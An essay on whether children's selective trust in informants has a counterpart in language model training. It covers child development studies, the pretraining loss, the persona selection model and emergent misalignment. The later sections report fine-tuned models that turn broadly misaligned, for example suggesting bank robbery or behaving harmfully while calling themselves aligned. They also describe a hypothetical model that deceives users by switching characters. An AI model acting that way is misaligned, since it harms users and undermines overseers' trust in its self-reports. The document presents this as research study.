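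Since neither method was better, children had no practical reason to copy their own group, and its bad behaviour gave them a reason not to. Yet belonging to a team they had only just joined influenced them more than its members' morals did. Families and friends presumably have a much stronger influence.

Wilks and colleagues also ran a study without rival groups, in Brisbane and in Borroloola, a small town in Australia's Northern Territory. Children aged four to eight saw a kind or an antisocial model perform actions that clearly served no purpose. The children in Borroloola copied more faithfully than those in Brisbane, but the model's morals did not affect how much children copied in either place. This agrees with the German result and makes it less likely that the result is specific to one culture.

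Group loyalty doesn't always determine what children copy. In earlier work with the marble box, which Schleihauf and Hoehl mention, membership of an arbitrary group had no effect on whether children kept performing useless actions after they had seen the short method. Perhaps loyalty determines which method children copy only when nothing else does, such as when both methods are equally bad.

Whom infants like may also depend on who seems to be on their side. Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues had infants aged 9 and 14 months choose between graham crackers and green beans, then showed them one puppet that shared their taste and another that didn't. The Association for Psychological Science's *Babies Prefer Individuals Who Harm Those That Aren’t Like Them* reports that the infants preferred characters who harmed the puppet with the other taste. If that finding holds up better than the hill experiment,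 infants won't always choose kind models, even when they choose ones they like.

### Learning an act and performing it

The evidence so far concerns whether children copy harmless actions by someone who has behaved badly elsewhere. The German children could copy a woman's way of opening a box, but they were not given a picture to tear up. Whether children copy the bad behaviour itself matters more for the argument about values.

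In *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses* (1965), the psychologist Albert Bandura showed 66 nursery-school children a film of a man attacking an inflatable doll in unusual ways, such as hitting it with a mallet, and shouting distinctive phrases. In one version another adult praised the man and gave him treats, in a second the adult scolded and hit him, and in a third nothing happened to him. When left in a room with the same toys, children who had seen the man punished copied fewer of his acts than the other children did.

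When Bandura then offered the children stickers and juice for showing him what the man had done, the difference between the groups disappeared. Children who had seen the man punished had learned his attacks just as well as the other children had, but had refrained from copying them. Similarly, older children can remember an ignorant speaker's word without accepting it as the object's name.

Experiments on copying can underestimate or overestimate the lasting effect of watching someone. A child who doesn't copy a cruel person may still have learned the act and be ready to use it when it is useful. A child who presses a useless button may just be playing, and may stop the next day. None of the experiments on antisocial models followed children long enough to see which behaviors they kept.

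In an earlier study by Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross (1963), the model's victim was a person. Children watched a film in which a man called Rocky took another man's toys by force. They copied Rocky's aggression more when he got away with it than when his victim fought back and won. Those who saw him get away with it also tended to say they would rather be like him than like his victim. Many of them called his behaviour mean or wicked, but they copied it because it had worked for him.

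Bandura's experiment is limited evidence about real aggression. A doll that springs upright when hit encourages a child to hit it again, so the children may have been copying a game. Hitting a toy after watching a film is also very different from bullying a classmate. But the difference between what the children learned and what they performed doesn't depend on whether the acts were truly aggressive, because Bandura measured both for the same acts in the same children.

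### Comparing claims with conduct

Children show much less selectivity when they copy actions than they did in the studies of claims that Tong and colleagues pooled. In the copying experiments, a model's moral behavior had little or no detectable effect, except on the preferences of 16-month-olds.

Some of this contrast may come from how the studies are designed. Studies of claims usually have a child choose between two informants, whereas most studies of copying show her one model at a time. A child may copy a cruel person because she has seen no other way to do the task, just as preschoolers often accept an unreliable speaker's word when nobody contradicts it. The marble experiment eventually included a second model, but the second model's method was also more efficient. The group study showed two equally poor methods, but children had to choose between morals and group loyalty. A fairer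 test would compare a kind model and a cruel one from the same group, using different but equally good methods.

Children also have good reason to be less choosy about whom they copy when an action is practical. A child has to take someone's word for the name of a squeegee, but once she sees a marble come out of a box, she knows the method works, whoever demonstrated it. The model's character matters only when she can't see the merit of an action, as with manners or unfamiliar food. This explanation fits the infants who ignored antisocial puppets' tastes, but not the children in Brisbane and Borroloola, who copied visibly pointless actions from antisocial models as readily as from kind ones.

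A child can object to an immoral act without first judging the character of the person who did it. When she sees one person tear up another's picture, she can see that the victim is upset and whether anyone helps. Bandura's experiments suggest that what happens to the wrongdoer then strongly affects whether she copies the act. If so, most children may refrain from copying the cruelty they see more because of how they react to the harm and how others respond to it than because they are reluctant to learn from cruel people. Children would still be filtering what they learn from others, but based on acts and their consequences, while the fourth premise of the argument is about choosing whom to learn from.

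## When children trust the wrong people, and whether selectivity is innate

Most of the evidence that children choose their informants well comes from experiments that give them two, but in daily life a child usually hears one adult at a time. Whether she believes that adult depends largely on her default trust, which is her readiness to accept what people tell her unless she has a reason not to.

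### One informant who keeps being wrong

Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu (2014), in *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants*, tested 182 three- and four-year-olds with an informant who had already made mistakes. When she named an object and nobody else spoke, the children systematically accepted the name. When a neutral newcomer also named the object, they preferred the newcomer's answer, so they had evidently noticed the mistakes. But when the newcomer was available and didn't offer a name, the children took the inaccurate informant's word rather than ask the newcomer.

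A child loses nothing by accepting a wrong name for an odd object. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, gave three-year-olds more reason to be careful. In each of eight rounds, an adult hid a sticker under one of two cups and told the child it was under the other. Children could keep any sticker they found. Of the 16 children who heard these false claims, nine believed the adult every time and never found a sticker, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*. Other children instead saw her silently place an arrow on the empty cup, and they soon learned to look under the other one.

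Jaswal thinks children have a specific bias to believe what people say, which saves them the work of evaluating every claim and usually serves them well because parents mostly tell them the truth. In a second study, children who could see and hear the deceiver were more likely to believe her than children who could only hear her.

The contrast with the arrow supports Jaswal's view less than it seems to. As the experiments with the mean puppet suggested, a child may keep trusting an informant and decide that her strange signal means "not here". The child can't reinterpret "it's under the yellow cup" as easily, because she already knows what the words mean.

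Mascaro and Sperber describe an experiment by Palmquist, Burns and Jaswal in which nobody was trying to deceive the child, which makes the result harder to explain away. Three-year-olds saw one informant hide a sticker while another paid no attention. The children trusted both equally when they pointed to a hiding place, but followed the one who knew when both used an unfamiliar signal instead. Familiar ways of communicating seem to make young children pay less attention to what the other person knows.

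In *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting liars*, Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2016) argue that young children overlook deception because they expect communication to be helpful. In their three studies, with 125 children, three-year-olds could hide information and tell lies in simple settings, but they tended to be honest when the same settings also gave them the chance to inform someone. Four-year-olds who could treat a statement as false still trusted deceptive informants. If the children had lacked the ability to lie or to recognise falsehood, they should have failed in the simple settings too.

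This doesn't explain why three-year-olds keep the expectation after hearing seven false claims in a row. Perhaps seven are too few to outweigh the thousands of true statements they have heard. They may also find it hard to doubt a claim even when they have reason to. *Savvy or haphazard* (2018) cites work by Jaswal and colleagues in which preschoolers needed some mental effort to doubt an informant's claim, even when their own experience contradicted it.

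Children would learn much less without default trust. Mascaro and Sperber describe someone who points to an unfamiliar flower and calls it a "gorgeous sobralia". The listener can infer what "sobralia" means only if she assumes that the speaker knows the flower's name and is being truthful. This assumption is also usually safe. Mascaro and Morin cite surveys in which American adults report telling fewer than two lies a day, although the surveys rely on honest self-reporting.

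Children who seem credulous may sometimes just be polite. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested a surprising claim and found it was false, but 43% of those with one kind of experimenter and 29% of those with another still endorsed it. Children can agree with an adult without believing her, so many of the experiments on names call for caution. Politeness is a less likely explanation for the sticker game, where children who went along with the adult lost a sticker.

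Children's default trust can be overcome. *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants* cites work in which a single experience of an adult's unreliability was enough to reverse young children's belief in her false claims. The results may differ from those of the sticker game because of what the children could check. Mascaro and Morin describe three-year-olds who rejected a claim that contradicted their own memory once they knew the speaker was unreliable. Children in the sticker game had seen nothing for themselves before choosing a cup.

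### Robots and people

Young children may be quicker to lose trust in machines than in people. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) had 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average, each learn new words from one person, robot or voice assistant that had named things either correctly or incorrectly. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted people, including those who had been wrong.

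In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant*, Li and Yow (2024) studied 120 Singaporean children aged three to five and found a similar difference only in the younger ones.

Children don't always prefer to learn from people, however. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment in which children chose a robot more often than a human when both had been reliable. Younger children preferred the robot more strongly, and older ones leaned increasingly towards the human. All three findings would make sense if young children are open to learning from either but forgive a person's mistakes more easily. The methods differ too much for us to be confident of that, since only the last experiment made children choose between the two.

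Some psychologists have proposed that children stop relying on an inaccurate informant for much the same reason that they stop playing with a broken toy. That would help explain why the effect is clearest with machines. A child may see a robot that calls a ball a shoe as broken, but assume that a person who does the same still means to help. Geng and colleagues found that children's beliefs about an informant's agency explained some of the variation in their trust of humans and voice assistants. These children were least selective about people, which matters for the argument about values because children learn how to behave mostly from people.

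### Leaving with a stranger

In most experiments, a child who trusts the wrong person learns a wrong word or picks an empty cup. Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, tested whether children would leave with a stranger, a decision that could be dangerous outside an experiment. At a kindergarten taking part in a safety programme, an assistant played with a child and then left to answer her phone. A minute later an unfamiliar woman came in, joined the game and said that she knew the child's parents. She gave some children their parents' real names and others wrong ones. Then she invited the child to come with her to a car outside to collect a gift.

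The researchers tested 60 children this way, and another 60 with a man as the stranger. The table shows how many agreed to leave.

| | Woman, correct names | Woman, wrong names | Man, correct names | Man, wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three- and four-year-olds | 11 of 16 | 8 of 14 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Five- and six-year-olds | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Well over half of the younger children agreed to go, and whether the stranger got the names right made no reliable difference. Almost none of the older children went with a stranger who got the names wrong, but nearly half went with the woman who got them right. The man's accuracy had a smaller effect on them, which could easily be due to chance. Older children who agreed to leave hesitated longer, but only for about four seconds on average.

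The older children had some reason for their trust, since someone who knows your parents' names is more likely to know your parents than someone who gets them wrong. But a stranger can easily find out a name, and knowing it isn't a sign of good intentions. Mou and colleagues point out that abductors often use accurate details like these to win a child's trust. If a deceiver has done some research, a child who pays attention to accuracy can therefore be easier to deceive than one who ignores it.

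Mou and colleagues also conclude that children trust female strangers more than male ones. But the totals are 27 of 60 for the woman and 23 of 60 for the man, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Safety teaching looks more important. All but one of the children who refused the woman knew that they shouldn't leave with strangers, compared with about half of those who went with her. Of the 23 who went with the man, only six knew the rule. But the researchers asked about the rule after the child had decided, and a child who has just refused may remember it more easily. Older children are also more likely both to know the rule and to refuse. If the teaching does help, some of a child's protection comes from adults' earlier warnings rather than from the child's own judgment of the stranger.

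### Appearance, power and pleasant news

Children also favour informants for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Preschoolers trust disabled or obese informants less than others, and *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* lists attractiveness, group membership and age among the other things that affect whom they learn from. Children also consider a speaker's accent. Someone with a local accent probably knows what people nearby call things, but the accent doesn't show whether they are honest. In some studies, children have given more weight to a speaker's past accuracy than to age or accent, so they use such cues mainly when they have little other information.

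Power is a more worrying influence, because a child who admires powerful people might learn from a bully. In *Preschoolers, but not yet toddlers, prefer to allocate epistemic trust to leaders than to bullies*, Margoni, Nava and Surian (2026) showed 445 Italian children, aged one and a half to eleven, animations of two geometric characters. Other characters bowed to the first and gave it their ball. The second hit the others with a stick and took their ball. The leader and the bully then each called a different object a "zaffo", and an experimenter asked the child for the zaffo.

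Among children who did not hand over a third, familiar object, 65% of three- and four-year-olds and 84% of nine- and ten-year-olds sided with the leader, but only 33% of toddlers did. The toddlers' result fell short of statistical significance, and a test of where they looked showed no preference, so it may not mean that the youngest children are drawn to whoever wins by force. Margoni and colleagues suggest that the toddlers may just have found the bully more noticeable.

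From about age four, children tend to avoid learning from someone who gets his way by hitting people. This tendency does not protect them from a bad role model whom others admire. If everyone in a family defers to an older cousin who is contemptuous of outsiders, their deference would make his opinions more persuasive to a child.

Children also like good news, which may be why they sided with the mean person who praised a painting. *Trait or testimony* reviews earlier studies with similar results. In one by Janet Boseovski, children aged three to seven saw an accurate and an inaccurate informant disagree about whether a new person was nice or mean. Most children said the person was nice, even when the accurate informant had called the person mean. In another study, a zookeeper and a motherly figure disagreed about whether an unfamiliar animal was cuddly or dangerous. Three- to five-year-olds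 tended to believe the zookeeper, but six- and seven-year-olds tended to believe whoever said the nicer thing.

This preference could interfere with warnings, one of the main ways adults protect children from bad models. If a father says that a neighbour is cruel and the neighbour's friend says that he is lovely, a child may believe the friend. The experiments used strangers' opinions of people the child would never meet, so a warning from a trusted parent might have more effect.

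### Whether selectivity is built in

There is much better evidence that children in ordinary surroundings reliably come to judge informants, perhaps by learning to, than that natural selection gave people a special mechanism for doing so. Someone who says that children have a "built-in" filter which language models lack could mean either claim.

Dan Sperber argues that communication wouldn't have lasted if listeners couldn't adjust their trust, which is also a case for an evolved mechanism. Michaelian (2013), in *The evolution of testimony*, sets out the biological side of this argument before criticising it. Biologists often explain honest signals between animals by how hard they are to fake, since only a healthy peacock can grow an impressive tail. Anyone can tell a lie, so this can't be what keeps human speech reliable, and Sperber concludes that listeners' vigilance does so instead.

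Michaelian replies that communication would collapse without checking only if lies were common enough to make blind trust disastrous, and that there is good reason to think they are rare. A more modest version of the argument claims only that listeners would do somewhat better if they could filter out some lies. But its defenders also have to show that the benefit of checking exceeds the effort, which they could assume if communication would collapse without checking.

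Michaelian also distinguishes watching for deception from detecting it. Research on lie detection has found only a few weak signs that someone is lying, so a listener can watch for lies and still miss them. He concludes that people usually avoid deception because most speakers are honest. Listeners do sometimes think hard about whether to believe someone, and this works well, but they do it too rarely to make much difference.

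Sperber and his colleagues answer that studies of lie detection overlook what matters, which is how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. The experiments with children give them some support, since four-year-olds use a speaker's record to decide whom to trust. But those experiments mostly concern speakers' competence, and Michaelian's argument is about their honesty. Three-year-olds fit his view well. They have almost no defence against a lone deceiver, yet learn a great deal that is true, presumably because the adults around them seldom lie to them.

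Cecilia Heyes, who explains much of selective trust by attention, thinks general-purpose learning can produce the selectivity that others attribute to a special mechanism. *Savvy or haphazard* describes how this might happen. A child may notice that people who look inside boxes usually find what is in them, or that people who speak with a certain posture and tone usually succeed. The child could then favour these people without having any concept of knowledge.

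The age at which selectivity appears can't settle whether it is innate. Researchers still dispute whether toddlers prefer accurate speakers, but even if 18-month-olds do, they could have learned to. Late development wouldn't rule out evolution either, since adult teeth also appear late and their growth isn't learned. Mascaro and Morin think children become warier partly because they spend more time with peers. If so, an evolved capacity may need experience before children use it.

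Comparing cultures might help show whether selectivity is innate, because a learned preference should vary with what children are exposed to. Margoni and colleagues report that preschoolers in some studies trusted a dominant character over a subordinate one, whereas Japanese children trusted the subordinate and Norwegian children showed no preference. They also cite a study in which Finnish children favoured prestige over dominance more than Colombian or American children did. These differences suggest that upbringing shapes how children respond to rank. They are weaker evidence about whether children learn to track accuracy, which few researchers have compared across countries.

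Selectivity may also vary between families. *Savvy or haphazard* cites a study in which children were more likely to side with an accurate informant if their parents held authoritarian values. The way these parents raise their children could explain this, but so could the genes they share.

### Whether it is a single ability

If children had one mechanism for judging what people know, those who did well on one test of selectivity should tend to do well on others. *Savvy or haphazard* reports a study of this prediction with 176 children aged three to six, who each took three tests of four questions. In the first, a confident woman and a hesitant woman gave different facts about an animal. In the second, one puppet looked inside a box, another only stood on it, and they disagreed about what was inside. The third was the usual test with an accurate and an inaccurate speaker.

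As a group, the children scored above chance on all three tests, but a child's score on one test was almost unrelated to their scores on the others. Neither understanding of other minds nor self-control reliably predicted any of the scores once the researchers allowed for age.

One interpretation is that children learn about confidence, access and accuracy separately, which would count against a single mechanism. But 72 of the children came back, usually within about two weeks, for new versions of the same tests, and their scores barely matched their own earlier ones. The correlations between visits were 0.18 for accuracy, 0.19 for confidence and −0.12 for the box. A test that hardly predicts itself can't be expected to predict anything else. The standard formula for this problem is

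observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

If the correlations between visits estimate reliability, accuracy and confidence scores that reflected exactly the same ability would still correlate at only about √(0.18 × 0.19), or 0.18. The study had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.21 or more, so it can't rule out a single ability hidden by a lot of noise. A lack of stable differences between children also wouldn't show that selectivity is learned, since all children could have much the same evolved mechanism.

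The poor match between visits limits what selectivity can explain. If these tests capture how children behave in daily life, a child who chooses her informants well one week may not do so the next, so we shouldn't expect skill at choosing to explain why one child grows up kinder than another. But a weak tendency that all children share could still influence people's values on average.

### What the argument about values needs

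The argument that selective trust weakens the analogy between children and language models doesn't depend on selectivity being innate. Nobody is born able to read, but nearly every child in a country with good schools learns to, and reading affects what they later believe. Similarly, the fourth premise holds if children reliably become selective and their selectivity shapes their values. There is fair evidence that children are reliably selective from about the age of four, at least when they can compare an accurate informant with an inaccurate one. It is harder to defend the claim that selectivity shapes their values if they usually believe whoever is talking to them.

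Whether selectivity is innate matters more to the sixth premise, that nothing else in the making of a model fully makes up for the missing filter. If children become selective by noticing which speakers turn out to be right, a model might learn something similar from a lot of text. If they rely on a mechanism that evolved to protect listeners from deception, we have less reason to expect a model to acquire it by predicting words. And if Michaelian is right that what people tell us is true mainly because speakers are honest, then a child's true beliefs depend mainly on the people around her, and the nearest equivalent for a model is its developers' choice of training text.

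## How language models treat the authors of their training text

Pretraining itself has no built-in preference for good informants. We can check this directly because its training rule fits on one line.

### What pretraining rewards

For each document, the model gets a score called the loss, which training tries to lower:

loss = Σ −log P(next token | preceding text)

The sum runs over every token in the document, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when P is close to 1 and a lot when P is low.

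The formula has no term for the author's honesty, kindness or knowledge. In the transcript from Buffalo, if a model gave "toma" a probability of 0.9 before the woman in pink said it, the word would add −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the model's loss. "Gobi" would add the same amount if the model gave it the same probability before the woman in yellow said it. A liar who always tells the same story may even be easier to predict than an honest expert who words every answer differently.

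An author's influence on the model depends on how much they wrote and how badly the model predicts it. Someone who posts a false theory on a hundred forums contributes far more tokens than a scientist who refutes it once. The training loss doesn't correct for this, but developers can by changing the corpus.

### Why a model still infers who is writing

A model that can tell authors apart will predict their text better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. Similarly, to continue a story well, a model has to represent what each character wants and knows. Anthropic describes a story completed by a version of Claude that had only been pretrained, in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that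 he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference.

An ideal predictor would consider every kind of author who might be writing and average their likely next words:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | author, text) × P(author | text)

The sum runs over possible authors, and the last factor is each author's probability given the text so far. Shafto and colleagues' model of a child uses the same kind of Bayesian reasoning, but the child uses what she infers about an informant to decide what is true, while the predictor uses inferences about the author to predict what the author will write.

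Suppose, to use invented numbers, that experts wrote 40% of the text on some question and gave the right answer 95% of the time, while cranks wrote the other 60% and gave the right answer 10% of the time. If nothing in the text indicates who is writing, the model should assign the right answer a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 44%.

Suppose the text contains a cue that an expert is nine times as likely as a crank to write, such as a correctly used technical term. The odds that an expert is writing rise from 0.4:0.6 to 3.6:0.6, which raises the probability from 40% to 86%. The table also shows the result for a cue that a crank is nine times as likely to write.

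| What the text contains | Probability that an expert is writing | Probability the model gives to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 40% | 44% |
| Cue that favours an expert | 86% | 83% |
| Cue that favours a crank | 7% | 16% |

A language model identifies what kind of author is writing without favoring the better one. It assigns the right answer a higher probability when the writer seems to be an expert than when the writer seems to be a crank.

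Pretraining rewards this behaviour and would penalise a preference for experts. If the question has only two possible answers, the model's average loss with no cue is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the model could always tell whether an expert or a crank was writing, the average would fall to 0.27, so pretraining favours using cues about the writer. But if it put 95% on the right answer whoever was writing, its average loss would be 1.70. A model could still learn which answer is right, since that would help it to predict what experts write. But pretraining wouldn't lead it to give that answer when the text seems to be by a crank.

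Real models only approximate this ideal, but there is evidence that they represent character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity corresponding to particular traits form early in pretraining. Adding one of these early patterns to the finished assistant's activity still changes how strongly the assistant shows the trait.

### Imitation without a wish to imitate

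Children also learn by watching and predicting other people, but Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, thinks pretraining resembles this only superficially. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) points out that in pretraining, observing that the next letter is "a" makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context. He calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". People don't turn observations into behavior this directly. Someone who watches a dancer may learn to predict the next step, but to dance it herself she has to send commands to her own legs, and her prediction doesn't contain those commands.

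On his account, people imitate others because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it, and this desire ultimately comes from the brain's reward signals. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model has no such motive, and training on either skateboarder's writing would make it better at writing like that person.

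The experiments with children support part of this. The children Bandura studied learned attacks that they didn't copy, so observing an act wasn't enough to make them perform it. But children's reasons for copying someone often had little to do with whether that person was good. Some copied Rocky because he succeeded, and others copied someone because they were on the same team. So even if Byrnes is right about why people imitate, wanting to be like someone protects a child's values only if that person is decent.

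Byrnes worries less about today's models than about future systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, which means trying things and repeating whatever earns reward. When people behave kindly in internet text, they usually aren't plotting something, so if a model copies them directly, its behaviour mostly stays kind. A system trained mainly by reinforcement could watch a man queue for ice cream and learn only that queuing is a way to get ice cream, not to follow the norm for its own sake. If Byrnes is right, a model that copies everyone is safer than one that copies no one, as long as most of the people in the text are decent.

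### Upbringing as a lever

An older argument holds that a good upbringing works only on a mind built to respond to it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, takes his title from a television story in which a captain removes a lever from an alien spaceship and installs it in his own, which can then pass through asteroids as the alien ship did. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was attached to. Yudkowsky thinks that people who hope to make an AI kind by raising it in a loving family make the captain's mistake. They notice the parents' behaviour, which varies between families, but overlook the inherited machinery that nearly all children share.

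His main example is an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The cold alone doesn't produce the coat. This animal needs more genetic machinery than one whose coat is always thick, because it also has to sense the cold and respond to it. Similarly, a lizard sent to college wouldn't become educated, because it lacks the machinery to learn what is taught there. Even children don't simply copy what they hear. Those who grow up among adults speaking a mixture of broken languages develop a creole with a proper grammar, which the adults' speech lacked.

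Yudkowsky was writing about programs that people would code by hand, but in a later dialogue, Alexander and Yudkowsky, he applies the argument to AI built on "anything like the present paradigm". The argument fits language models only in part, because a lizard learns nothing at college and a model learns a great deal from text, including how kind people talk. It does establish that the same experience can affect two learners differently. A child who receives kindness tends to return it, but a model that reads about kindness learns to predict it. We still have to find out how training turns that prediction into an assistant's behaviour.

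Viteri makes the opposing case in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, the source of the earlier example of the AI that finishes its mother's sentences. He argues that an AI's training data and procedure matter more than its hardware or design. He notes that sufficiently accurate neural networks tend to form the same concepts, such as detectors for curves in images, and expects something similar for values. In his view, any civilisation able to build advanced AI, even one of octopuses, would first have had to learn to cooperate on a huge scale. But he expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, so he doesn't think good values will arrive in time without help.

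In the comments, Byrnes asks him to imagine a chess program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. The family's love would make no difference to it. Byrnes also considers an AI that has an internal hunger signal but learns only by predicting what it sees and hears. It would learn to ignore the signal, because its hunger doesn't help it predict what people will do next. By the same reasoning, a signal of admiration would have no effect unless it improved the predictions.

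Viteri accepts that programmers have to shape how an AI interacts with its surroundings, but thinks they can do so lightly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to classify the training procedure, which Viteri counts as part of the upbringing and Yudkowsky would count as machinery. Either way, the loss determines what a model learns from a kind or cruel author, and the pretraining loss does not distinguish between the two.

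### Whether post-training makes the missing choice

A defender of the analogy can concede that pretraining has no filter and still argue that it is much like childhood. Children too can store what people who set a bad example say and do, without accepting or copying it. A child's decency depends less on what she has stored than on what she says and does. Similarly, pretraining stores what every kind of author writes, and post-training determines which of them the model will write like. If so, we should compare a child with the finished assistant, because a pretrained model corresponds only to the child's memory.

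Byrnes himself gives this reply some support. He describes post-training as favouring some patterns from pretraining over others and developing few new ones. In his made-up example, the chance that a model correctly proves a difficult theorem is one in 10⁵⁰ before any training and one in a thousand after pretraining. Training on people's ratings then raises it to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. On these numbers, pretraining makes the proof 10⁴⁷ times more likely and post-training only another 300 times. But the last step turns a model that almost never gives the proof into one that often does.

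Post-training is selective in a different way from a child. While learning, a child can notice who is speaking and discount what that person says. Developers intervene mostly after pretraining, and they reward the model's replies rather than the sources it learned them from. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the assistant may therefore be a patchwork of many speakers' personas, with values that nobody intended.

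Byrnes points out that someone rating a reply can't tell lasting kindness from kindness that ends when there is something to gain. Rewarding kind replies therefore removes grumpy and incoherent behaviour, but it doesn't change the ratio of sincere to treacherous kindness. He thinks internet text makes that ratio favourable to begin with. If so, a model's good values would come largely from the people who wrote the text, and post-training would mainly bring those values out.

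### The persona selection model

Anthropic proposed the persona selection model, which derives predictions from the idea that post-training selects a character. In this account, the Assistant is one of many characters that a language model can simulate, alongside real people, fictional ones and other AI systems. To predict the effect of training a model to give a certain reply, we should ask what sort of character would give it. Training should make the Assistant more like that character in other ways too.

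One version of this idea treats further training as Bayesian evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

As an invented example, suppose the model starts with a one in a thousand probability that the Assistant is malicious. Suppose also that an honest assistant hides a security flaw in its code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. One example of flawed code raises the probability of malice to about 5%, and a second raises it to about 71%. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a class on security, an honest assistant would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the examples would not change the probability.

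Developers can use this effect to keep a model from becoming broadly malicious when they train it on the same flawed code, by changing the user's request to ask for that code openly. Anthropic compares this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in a school play.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the account is complete, and considers it too strong to equate further training with Bayesian updating. In one test, a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide whether it solved a harmless probability problem (heads) or worked out how to poison a city's water (tails). Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In tests of this kind, its pretrained version typically gave the two sides about the same probability. If the model were purely a simulator that had learned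 a new character, its predictions for the user's coin toss should not have changed, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that wasn't the Assistant's.

It is also unclear whether all of an assistant's aims belong to the character. The underlying model might have aims of its own and merely act the part, or it might have no more will than the laws of physics. Between these extremes, it might switch characters to serve a purpose that none of them has. Anthropic imagines a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers trained it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could answer as Bob when the Olympics came up and as Alice otherwise. The system would deceive users although neither character lied, so choosing honest characters wouldn't guarantee an honest assistant.

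Anthropic expects that much more post-training could teach models things that have little to do with any character from pretraining. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but Anthropic found no sign that year that the account was predicting behaviour less well.

### Bad habits that spread

Emergent misalignment is a good test of the persona selection model. It happens when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) to behave badly in one narrow way, and it then behaves badly in unrelated ways. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect mostly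 disappeared when the same code appeared as material for a security course, as the persona selection model predicts.

Training on data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers had this effect, but the corresponding correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, and the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it had a "bad boy" persona.

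To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brought out a type of character the model had already learned to write.

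Nadaf tested that idea against a rival explanation, that bad behaviour spreads only because the changes needed for the narrow task happen to disturb everything else. He gave a model with 14 billion parameters the same replies twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. Because the replies were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity had to reflect how it represented the speaker. Much the same difference appeared in four unrelated topics.

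He then fine-tuned the model on bad examples while blocking this part of its activity. The block reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equally large random part made no difference. When he added the reckless pattern to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

The result is strong evidence that the misalignment spreads through the model's representation of the speaker, but weaker evidence that this representation includes only the speaker's character. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which may be why the misalignment didn't spread. When Nadaf trained this model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. The persona selection model predicts more misalignment without the educational purpose.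 A finer measure, based on the first step of training, did show the expected difference, but a theory about how assistants behave should also predict their answers.

Other results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't select a single villainous persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad examples, then asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. They also recorded how often at least one of ten answers to a question was harmful.

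| Training examples | Chose the description of a misaligned AI | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, financial and sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice behaved badly and described themselves accordingly. The other three also behaved badly but described themselves as aligned. The persona selection model can accommodate this result, since a hypocrite would do the same, but Weckauff and colleagues note that it doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. It is therefore of little use to developers who want to predict whether a badly behaved model will describe itself accurately.

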